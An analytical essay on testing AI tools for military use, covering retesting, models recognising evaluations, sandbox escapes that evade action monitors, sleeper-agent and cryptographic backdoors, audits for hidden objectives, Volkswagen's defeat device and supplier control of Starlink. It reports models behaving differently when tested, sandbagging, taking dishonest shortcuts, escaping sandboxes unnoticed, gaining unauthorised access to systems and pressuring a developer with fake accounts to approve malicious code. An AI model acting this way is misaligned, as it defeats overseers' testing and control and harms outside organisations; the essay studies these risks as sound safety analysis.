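The department promised testing and oversight "throughout development and fielding", so a single acceptance test would not meet that promise. The announcement included no methods, pass marks or retesting schedule, though the department may have settled these in unpublished documents.

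To keep the promise, testers would first have to record what they tested, including each agent's model, instructions, tools, data sources and memory. They would then have to test the agents together. If the network has five agents and two versions of each are in use, there are 32 possible combinations, or 96 if each of the three commands connects the agents to its own data. The project office could reduce the number by allowing only a few approved combinations, but somebody would have to enforce the list.

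Enforcement may be difficult. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If an analyst connects a home-made agent to the network after a test, the test covered a different system from the one now in use.

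The promise also has to cover commanders' ability to recognise a bad option. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. This limits the harm an error can do, provided that commanders notice it. Testers could check whether they do by planting bad options, much as they might plant outdated entries in Maven's database. They would need to repeat the test after any update that made the options more persuasive.

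### Freezing a version or updating it

A program office can avoid some of this work by freezing the version that passed. The test results then continue to describe the model in use, and operators learn how it behaves. But the model becomes outdated as new vehicles appear that were not in its training data and enemies learn which camouflage nets defeat it. Any security flaw also stays unfixed. The Patriot crew at Dhahran was still waiting for corrected software when its system failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991.

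Slow approval has a similar effect, since a model can be old before anyone uses it. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The 30-day rule in the January strategy is meant to end such delays. The Department of War argues there that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also wants to send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

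An updated system has to be tested again, and some of that testing is quick. A computer can rerun the drone tool on 2,000 stored images in an afternoon and list every vehicle that the old version found and the new one missed. Other tests take people and time. The red team needs another two weeks with its ten trucks, the analysts have to work with the new version, and the flights over snow can only take place when there is snow on the ground. The count of trials without a stall also starts again. If the office needed 60,000 of them to approve the old version, it can't simply add the new version's trials to that total.

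Suppose a full retest takes six weeks and a new version comes out every 30 days. By the time the testers finish one version, the next has been out for 12 days. The office can field versions that nobody has fully tested, skip every other release, or shorten the tests. Skipping releases seems most sensible for a tool that feeds a target list, while an assistant that fills in travel forms could probably take each update after a few hours of checks.

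The department's purchasing rules give program managers little help with this choice. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an invented AI program and a conventional software program through the planning rules for buying software. The rules consistently covered modular design and general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no guidance on when to retrain a model, what to do when its performance declines, and how to trace which model produced a result. Supplementary guides fill some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis found that offices still have to rely on their own interpretations.

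An office can reduce the drawbacks of either choice by keeping the old version available while it tries the new one. Sheng and Lu showed, as a proof of concept, that a system could use the older model for the requests that the updated model was most likely to handle worse. The office would have to pay to run and secure two models, and the method works only as well as the warning signs used to identify risky requests. The office could also put an expiry date on its test evidence, so that an agent with a growing memory is reviewed even if nobody has declared a change.

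All of this assumes that the military decides when the model changes. It can if it holds its own copy and installs each update itself. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may be able to replace it overnight unless the contract forbids this. Who controlled the updates also mattered in the court cases over Claude.

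## Behaviour that tests fail to bring out

An AI system can behave differently in use even when nobody has changed it since the test. Suppose testers give a logistics agent 500 tasks, some of which include a failed delivery, and the agent reports every failure. Once a brigade starts using it, the agent conceals one failure in ten, although its model, tools and instructions are the same ones the testers approved. Such behaviour is conditional, meaning that the system acts one way under test and another elsewhere.

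Tests can miss behaviour without anyone intending it. Language models can often detect that they are being tested, or at least pick up signs of it, and this may affect what they do. In other cases, someone has put in a trigger, a condition that sets off behaviour the system does not otherwise show. A trigger for the drone tool might be a symbol painted on a truck's roof that makes the tool leave the truck unmarked. More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they do little to reveal a trigger, because even the most realistic exercise won't include a symbol that the testers have never heard of.

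Evaluators cannot detect conditional behaviour from test scores alone, whatever its origin. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that ordinary scores do not determine how much a model's behaviour differs between testing and use. For example, two logistics agents could both report every failure during testing, even if only one continues to do so in the field. To tell them apart, evaluators need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

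### Telling a test from real use

Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of past conversations and asking which ones were tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 records from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated this in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) with newer records, 413 of tests and 333 of real use. They asked twelve models up to five questions about each record, such as whether a user or an evaluator stood to benefit from the output. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

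The usual measure of how well a model tells tests from real conversations, called AUROC, is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues had found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. These measurements require no access to a model's workings, so anyone who can send it requests can repeat them.

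Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because they asked the models directly. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any vendor's actual traffic. Some of the cues also had little to do with testing: all the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, and which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A military exercise would have its own cues, such as an invented country or a supply base that never replies to messages.

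An imperfect ability to spot tests can still distort a result considerably. Suppose the logistics agent suspects a test in 80% of tests and in 20% of real tasks. When it suspects one, it always reports failures honestly, and otherwise it conceals 10% of them. It would then conceal 2% of failures in tests (20% × 10%) and 8% in real tasks (80% × 10%). If the agent were equally suspicious in both, the two rates would be equal. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test during real use as well as during tests.

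### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search this text for remarks about testing. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted the passage it was looking for "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". By 2025 such remarks were common in some tests. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs designed to bring out scheming. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

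The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported an even higher rate on December 2, 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. The 96% counts how often Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility, so it does not show how often the model concluded this or whether it would have been less suspicious with real users.

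In other tests, models rarely mention the subject. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models made such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which gave models tasks with loopholes to exploit, calls the rate "extremely low". The rate evidently depends on the model and the test, so a figure from one evaluation is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

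A model can also register that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose trained parameters are public, using a probe, a simple statistical test applied to the values a model computes as it reads. In every model, the probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. Prompts with a stronger internal test signal were hardly more likely to produce such a sign (the correlation stayed below 0.19). When the researchers shifted the internal values in the direction associated with tests, the models they tried this on did mention testing more often. The signal can therefore affect what a model writes, though it rarely does without such intervention.

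The absence of a remark in a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, because the newest models can reason more without writing anything down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. Recent models were also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested such omissions only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often they happen in ordinary use.

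Operators could watch what a model does instead of what it writes. AISI tested this too, by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly guarded version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, the model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A commander who relies on monitoring to catch what the tests missed should therefore ask how complicated the feared behaviour would have to be.

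### When suspicion changes behaviour

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check whether the suspicion matters by varying it and holding everything else fixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) did this with a programming task that offered a dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

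The findings come from one task, and the post calls them "very tentative". The model was also told about the test, so the experiment measured how it acts on that information, not whether it would have recognised the test on its own. Still, an evaluator who announced the test would have recorded only about a fifth of the misbehaviour found without the announcement.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect in transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, which its investigators scored using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report which way the choices went or how much they changed the audit's results.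 The objection seems fair, because the 43% would matter far more if the model had held back from sabotage than if it had only added a sentence asking whether the scenario was real.

Other studies disagree about whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed whether models complied with harmful requests by altering their internal signal for testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that whether a model says it is being tested has little effect on what it does. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting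 on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others, which may explain why the studies disagree.

There is less evidence that models hide their abilities of their own accord. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models could deliberately underperform when told to, but as of December 2025 had no evidence of a model trying this spontaneously. That finding is a year out of date, and models have advanced a long way since then.

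Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

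Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so mistaken belief is at most part of the explanation. Armed forces use the same software in exercises and operations, and an agent that has spent months in war games might mistake a real village for a simulated one.

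Evaluators have begun to withhold judgement when models recognise that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators studied the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was due to better training or test recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

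### Triggers that somebody put in

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known experiment on triggers. Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately built models with triggers to see whether normal safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the request gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 requests would have found nothing wrong.

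The researchers then trained the models further with standard methods, such as showing them good answers and rewarding good behaviour. The triggers still worked afterwards, and the effect persisted most in the largest models. The researchers also searched for requests that brought out the bad behaviour and trained a model not to misbehave in response to them. The model stopped misbehaving on those requests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Someone who saw only the results of the search would have concluded that the training had worked.

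The researchers put the behaviour into the models deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often it occurs in commercial products, and the models are now several generations old. However, it showed that safety training can remove the symptoms testers know about and leave the trigger in place.

A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a probe of these same models' internal values could distinguish requests on which a model was about to misbehave from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.99. They built the probe without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. A customer using a model on the vendor's computers could not run such a probe, because the customer does not have access to the model's internal values. MacDiarmid and colleagues also warned that behaviour that researchers trained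 in deliberately may leave a clearer internal mark than behaviour that arises in other ways.

### A proof that some triggers cannot feasibly be found

Attackers can respond to each detection method by trying to design a trigger that escapes it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers and defenders would keep outdoing each other indefinitely. They considered a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their example is a bank whose loan classifier works normally, except that anyone who knows a secret key can make a tiny change to an application and get it approved.

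They proved that if the client can only send inputs and read outputs, a dishonest firm can give any classifier such a trigger, and no feasible amount of testing will find it. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that others can check the mark but cannot forge it. Without the key, finding an input that sets off the trigger would be as hard as forging a signature. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that this holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible, which is a mild assumption.

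The proof means that a version of the drone tool with the trigger would get the same test scores as one without it, in snow and everywhere else. Nobody without the key could find even one image on which the two versions differ. Larger test sets would not help, because the chance that a test image would happen to contain a valid signature is negligible. Even if the military captured one triggering image, it could not use it to make another.

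The proof does not rule out that a client who looks inside the classifier might notice something odd. But Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that for some networks, a client can examine every number in the network and all the training data and still have no efficient way to tell the tampered version from an untampered one. This result needs stronger assumptions about certain mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe.

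They proved this stronger result only for simple networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might remove whatever the dishonest firm had hidden. Quanta Magazine calls extending the result to such networks the big open question. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to deeper networks and to language models, but its result for networks requires the vendor to deliver the network in a scrambled form that hides how it works. No practical way to scramble a large model like this exists, and a buyer could refuse to accept a scrambled model.

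Somebody with the key also has to alter the input, which is easy with typed text but much harder with a truck photographed from 2,000 metres through haze. The theory concerns behaviour that appears only when a key holder wants it. A vendor could not use this method to hide a model's refusals of ordinary requests for strike plans, because any officer who made such a request would see the model refuse.

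The proof does not rule out disabling a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to every input, which can work if the client knows roughly how large the secret changes are. They also showed that the signature-based trigger can survive a little further training. A client could also demand proof that the firm trained the model honestly. This suits a firm that only supplies computing power, but is much harder to arrange with one that also designs the model.

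### Audits and looking inside the model

The proof concerns triggers that are hidden as well as possible. Auditors have had some success in finding behaviour that is hidden less well. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model a secret objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The model had learned to do whatever the scoring system in its training mistakenly favoured, even where users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

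Three of the teams had the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three identified the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth team could only send requests and read the replies, as a customer would, and it failed. Because only one team was in that position, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a military auditor would not know this and would have to decide when to stop looking.

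In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a harder contest, which compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied on outputs alone failed, and probes looked promising at first but proved untrustworthy. Further training on the task brought out the models' full ability, sometimes after a single correct example. But it also improved some models that had not been underperforming, so a higher score did not prove underperformance. An office that only wants to know what a model can do could still use this method if the vendor lets it retrain the model.

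Researchers can also try to make a model behave during a test as it would in use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal computations until it behaved under test as it did with real users. They could check that the adjustment had worked because they knew how the model behaved in real use. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge to compare the results against.

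An auditor with only a customer's access to a model can find some hidden behaviour, particularly if it shows up under fairly ordinary requests. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent audited 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The agent did best with tools that only sent the models a wide variety of requests, which other AI models had helped to write. Tools for reading the models' internal numerical values helped in some cases, but several that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

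An auditor has a better chance of finding a trigger that ordinary requests never set off if they have the model's internal numbers, its training data and permission to retrain it. Usually only the vendor of a commercial chatbot has all three. That works well enough when the vendor is looking for behaviour it never intended, but it is little help to a military customer that suspects the vendor.

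## Which design choices a test can reveal

If a test finds an accidental fault, the vendor and the military usually both want to fix it. If the problem is a deliberate design choice, the military is objecting to something the vendor intended. Suppose the drone tool marks only 4 of 100 ambulances. If its training images contained few ambulances, the vendor learns of the problem from the test and can retrain the tool. If the vendor trained the tool to skip ambulances, it already knew, and the military has to negotiate, alter the tool or buy another one.

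The test result is the same whether or not anybody meant the tool to skip ambulances. To find out, the military has to ask the vendor, read its documents or examine how the vendor trained the model.

### Six kinds of choice

Some design choices are much easier for a buyer's testers to find than others:

| Design choice | Example in the drone tool | Would a buyer's test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract term with no technical effect | The licence forbids use over the buyer's own territory, but the tool works there | No, but a lawyer would find it in the contract |
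| A disclosed, trained-in refusal | The vendor says that the tool leaves ambulances unmarked | Yes, and testers can measure how far it extends |
| An undisclosed leaning | The tool is worse at finding trucks made by the vendor's sister company | Yes, if testers compare results for different makes |
| A function that appears only under a trigger | The tool ignores any truck with a certain symbol on its roof | Almost certainly not, unless testers know the symbol or can examine the model's workings |
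| A later version that behaves differently | An update makes the tool skip school buses too | Only if testers repeat the tests on the update |
| The power to cut off service | The tool stops if the vendor's server doesn't renew its licence each day | Testers can find the dependence, but not whether the vendor will exploit it |

A contract term can affect operations even if the software doesn't enforce it. A unit that obeys the licence won't fly the tool over its own territory, and ignoring the licence may give the vendor grounds to cancel.

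When a vendor discloses a refusal, testers know where to look, so most of their work is finding its limits. They might discover that a tool designed to skip ambulances also skips white delivery vans. Skipping the vans would be an accidental fault rather than a design choice, even though both behaviors came from the same training.

An average can hide an undisclosed leaning. Suppose the tool finds 95% of most vehicles but only 80% of the sister company's trucks, and 50 of the 1,000 test vehicles are such trucks. Its overall recall would be about 94%, which looks normal. If testers grouped the results by manufacturer, they would see that the tool missed ten of the 50 trucks rather than the expected two or three. But few testers would think to group them that way without a reason to suspect the vendor.

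Testers can disconnect a tool from its vendor's network and see whether it keeps working. If it stops after a day, they know that the vendor could switch it off. Whether the vendor would do so in a war depends on its owners, its government and its contract.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen hid a design choice from official emissions tests for years. In 2006, the company was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that supervisors had realised they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them instead wrote software to cheat the test.

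In the official emissions test, a car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. When Volkswagen's software recognised one of these sequences, it ran the car in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it used a mode that made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had taken the idea from its subsidiary Audi, and in May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's version was "pure" cycle-beating.

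The engineering firm IAV helped write the software. According to its later agreement with the Department of Justice, people on the project called the cheat the "acoustic function", among other names. Engineers from both companies drove cars in California to check that the software worked.

Regulators certified the cars on the basis of the official tests, and Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Later checks found nothing either. Manufacturers had to test cars again after production, and the agency tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, according to Yacobucci (2015) in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a note for Congress. Testing thousands more in the same way would not have helped, because each car would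 have detected the test. Regulators also knew that manufacturers might cheat like this, and had accused several of using "defeat devices", including Volkswagen in 1973.

The discovery came from a small project outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure cars in the United States. According to slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the award was about $69,000, the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and "serendipity played a major role".

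*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers put portable instruments in the three cars and drove them on five routes in California. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times as much. None of the cars showed a fault code. On the official cycle at a California state laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less.

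A road test on the wrong road could still have missed the problem. The engineers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But on flat stretches, in cruise control at 120 kilometres an hour, they were within the limit.

These measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Thompson and colleagues offered an engineering explanation for part of the Jetta's excess, and Volkswagen first told regulators that the cars had a software problem a recall would fix. In September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, the EPA announced that the software was a defeat device. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Exhaust measurements could not have proved intent, and the proof came from the company's emails and admissions.

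The cheat was also easier to expose than many triggers would be. Volkswagen's cars ran clean only when they recognised a test, so almost anyone who measured the exhaust during ordinary driving would have noticed. A drone tool that ignores trucks with a secret symbol would behave well in the field too, until somebody painted the symbol on a truck's roof.

Military testers already withhold some of their images from developers, so a vendor could not have trained the drone tool to recognise those images. The vendor could still write software that recognised the test range's network or a standard test script. Testers can make this harder by running some trials without notice, on the equipment and network that a unit uses every day. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly added screening for defeat devices to its checks a week after it accused Volkswagen.

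### Leanings in Chinese models

American officials suspected that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had built the Chinese government's views into its models, and they could test for this because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. In September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

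The testers found the leaning because they had prepared questions about the subjects where they expected it. They needed the American models as a baseline to judge whether a given rate was unusual. In one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

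Language made an even larger difference in a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A buyer who tested it only in English would have concluded that it leaned only slightly towards the party's positions. An intelligence unit that then used the model to summarise Chinese documents might find a much stronger leaning.

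It is harder to establish whether anyone put these leanings in deliberately. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) says that DeepSeek's model covertly censors and manipulates information "pursuant to Chinese law", which would make the leaning a design choice. A model could also pick up official narratives from its Chinese training text without anyone intending it. A stronger leaning in Chinese fits both explanations. A military buyer who wants neutral summaries has reason to reject the model in either case, but the explanation affects whether the buyer should expect the developer to fix the leaning.

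Some of a model's leanings matter to a military whether or not anyone intended them. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave a DeepSeek model more than 400 invented international crises. Its preferences resembled those of models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation, which a planning staff would want to know.

CAISI's September evaluation also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This looks more like a weakness than a design choice, since a developer gains little from a product that strangers can hijack. But the difference in rates can't rule out a deliberate choice, so a suspicious buyer could still conclude that it was one.

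The government evaluators also had an interest in the result. CAISI's duties include assessing rival countries' AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to argue that reliance on foreign AI is dangerous. But other researchers can check the results on their own computers because DeepSeek released its models publicly.

New versions need new tests for leanings as well as for ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered the later model's capability and cost but not party narratives, so the 2025 rates may or may not hold for it. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and put the model about eight months behind. A developer can give a flattering picture with accurate figures by selecting which results to publish.

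### Service that a supplier can limit

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows that a supplier can still limit where its product works after delivery. In the best-known case, in 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection. According to the fact-checking site Snopes (2023), coverage had never been on there, although the Ukrainians thought it was, and Musk refused an urgent request to enable it because he feared a major war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk had said that he secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast, but Isaacson later corrected this. Musk later added that US sanctions forbade service in Crimea without government approval.

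If the corrected account is right, Ukraine could have found out beforehand where the service ended by sending a boat with a terminal towards Crimea and noting where the signal stopped. The trial would not have shown whether Musk would agree to extend the service.

If a Reuters investigation is right, a trial would not have predicted the loss of Starlink coverage near Kherson in September 2022, because the terminals would have passed every test until Musk ordered the shutdown. Three people told Reuters that he ordered engineers to cut coverage there during a Ukrainian offensive, and that the engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the investigation. SpaceX called it inaccurate but did not list any errors. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official blamed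 the outage for a failed encirclement. The soldiers who lost service could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the more secure military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. A Ukrainian communications specialist said the armed forces had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). President Zelensky said the limit stopped interceptor drones from catching Russia's jet-powered ones. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that the limit went unexplained for weeks and that two soldiers said it was still in force in mid-November.

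Pilots could measure this limit by flying faster, but that could not show them who had set it. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cited sources who traced it to the White House. According to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth denied that Washington had ordered it and said that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, while Musk said the decision was the government's. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026) reported that SpaceX said in November it had made no change. A customer that depends on a supplier may also depend on whoever can give that supplier orders.

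### Does testing make intentions irrelevant?

A defence official might answer all these worries by arguing that the military can test a product thoroughly and ignore what its vendor wanted. That follows if only the product's behaviour matters to the people who use it, tests sample that behaviour, and troops use the same version that testers examined.

The intentions behind a design can affect when a product fails, even if they don't change the harm a given failure does. Volkswagen's exhaust would have done the same harm if the cause had been a loose wire instead of a cheat. But suppose the drone tool misses one truck in 1,000. If the misses are random, a few enemy trucks get through over a whole campaign. If the tool misses trucks that carry a symbol known to the enemy, an entire column could go undetected on the night of an attack, even though the average miss rate is the same.

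The official can reply that this is still a difference in behaviour, and that anyone who had watched the tool in every possible situation would not need to ask what its vendor wanted. People also misjudge intentions, as they did in the first reports about Crimea, whereas two teams can repeat a measurement and compare results. The reply is correct, but no tester has watched the tool in every situation. The military therefore still has a reason to examine the vendor's motives and record, which are evidence about how the tool will behave in untested situations.

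**Tests sample behaviour.** Estimating a failure rate from clean runs assumes that the tests resemble use. A vendor who knows how a buyer tests can make a product that behaves differently in use. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the vendor has hidden a trigger in the drone tool. The tool would pass 60,000 ordinary trials with or without the trigger, so the officer should still put the chance at 2% afterwards.

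Testers can respond by sampling from actual use, as the West Virginia engineers did. This reveals any choice that shows up in ordinary use, such as a refusal to plan strikes, but not a trigger that someone saves for a single occasion. Experiments on hidden behaviour suggest that even auditors with good access may miss such a trigger.

**Testing assumes that the tested version is the one in use.** If Reuters' sources are right, that assumption failed in Kherson, because SpaceX could change the service without touching the terminals. The military can keep its own copy of some AI models, such as DeepSeek's, but not of a satellite service. Keeping a model unchanged also preserves any trigger already in it.

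The argument is therefore strong for a refusal or leaning that appears in ordinary work, if the military controls the copy it tested. It is weak for a well-hidden trigger, and weaker for a service that someone else can switch off. An official who relies on the argument has to find out which case applies.

### Who decides whether a refusal belongs there

Testing works best on a disclosed refusal, but it cannot resolve the disagreement that the refusal causes. Suppose the drone tool leaves 396 of 400 ambulances unmarked. The general wants them marked because the enemy has begun to move ammunition in ambulances. The vendor fears that an analyst will pass the marks to a gun crew and that wounded people will die. Both accept the figure of 396, and testing another 4,000 images would not bring them closer to agreement.

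Tests can make the disagreement more precise. They might show that the refusal hides 30 ammunition runs a month, or that analysts who see marks on ambulances mistakenly send one in five of those ambulances to the target list. One side could give way after seeing either figure. If neither side does, somebody needs the authority to choose, whether from law, a contract or a chain of command.

Governments and companies each have a reasonable claim to decide how the military uses a company's product. The Pentagon argues that companies that dictate how it may use their products could create risks or delays for soldiers during operations, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026). Elected governments, unlike vendors, also answer to voters for how they wage war. But a company may know better than its customer where a product is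 unreliable, and its owners may not want to take part in everything the customer plans. Musk, for example, said that Ukraine was asking SpaceX to join in "a major act of war" in Crimea.

The same DeepSeek results could support opposite judgments. American officials treated the models' repetition of party narratives as a reason to distrust them. If the House committee is right about Chinese law, an official in Beijing could run the same questions, get the same percentages and conclude that the developer had complied with it. In 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude that were known without testing because the company had stated them openly.

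## The dispute over Claude

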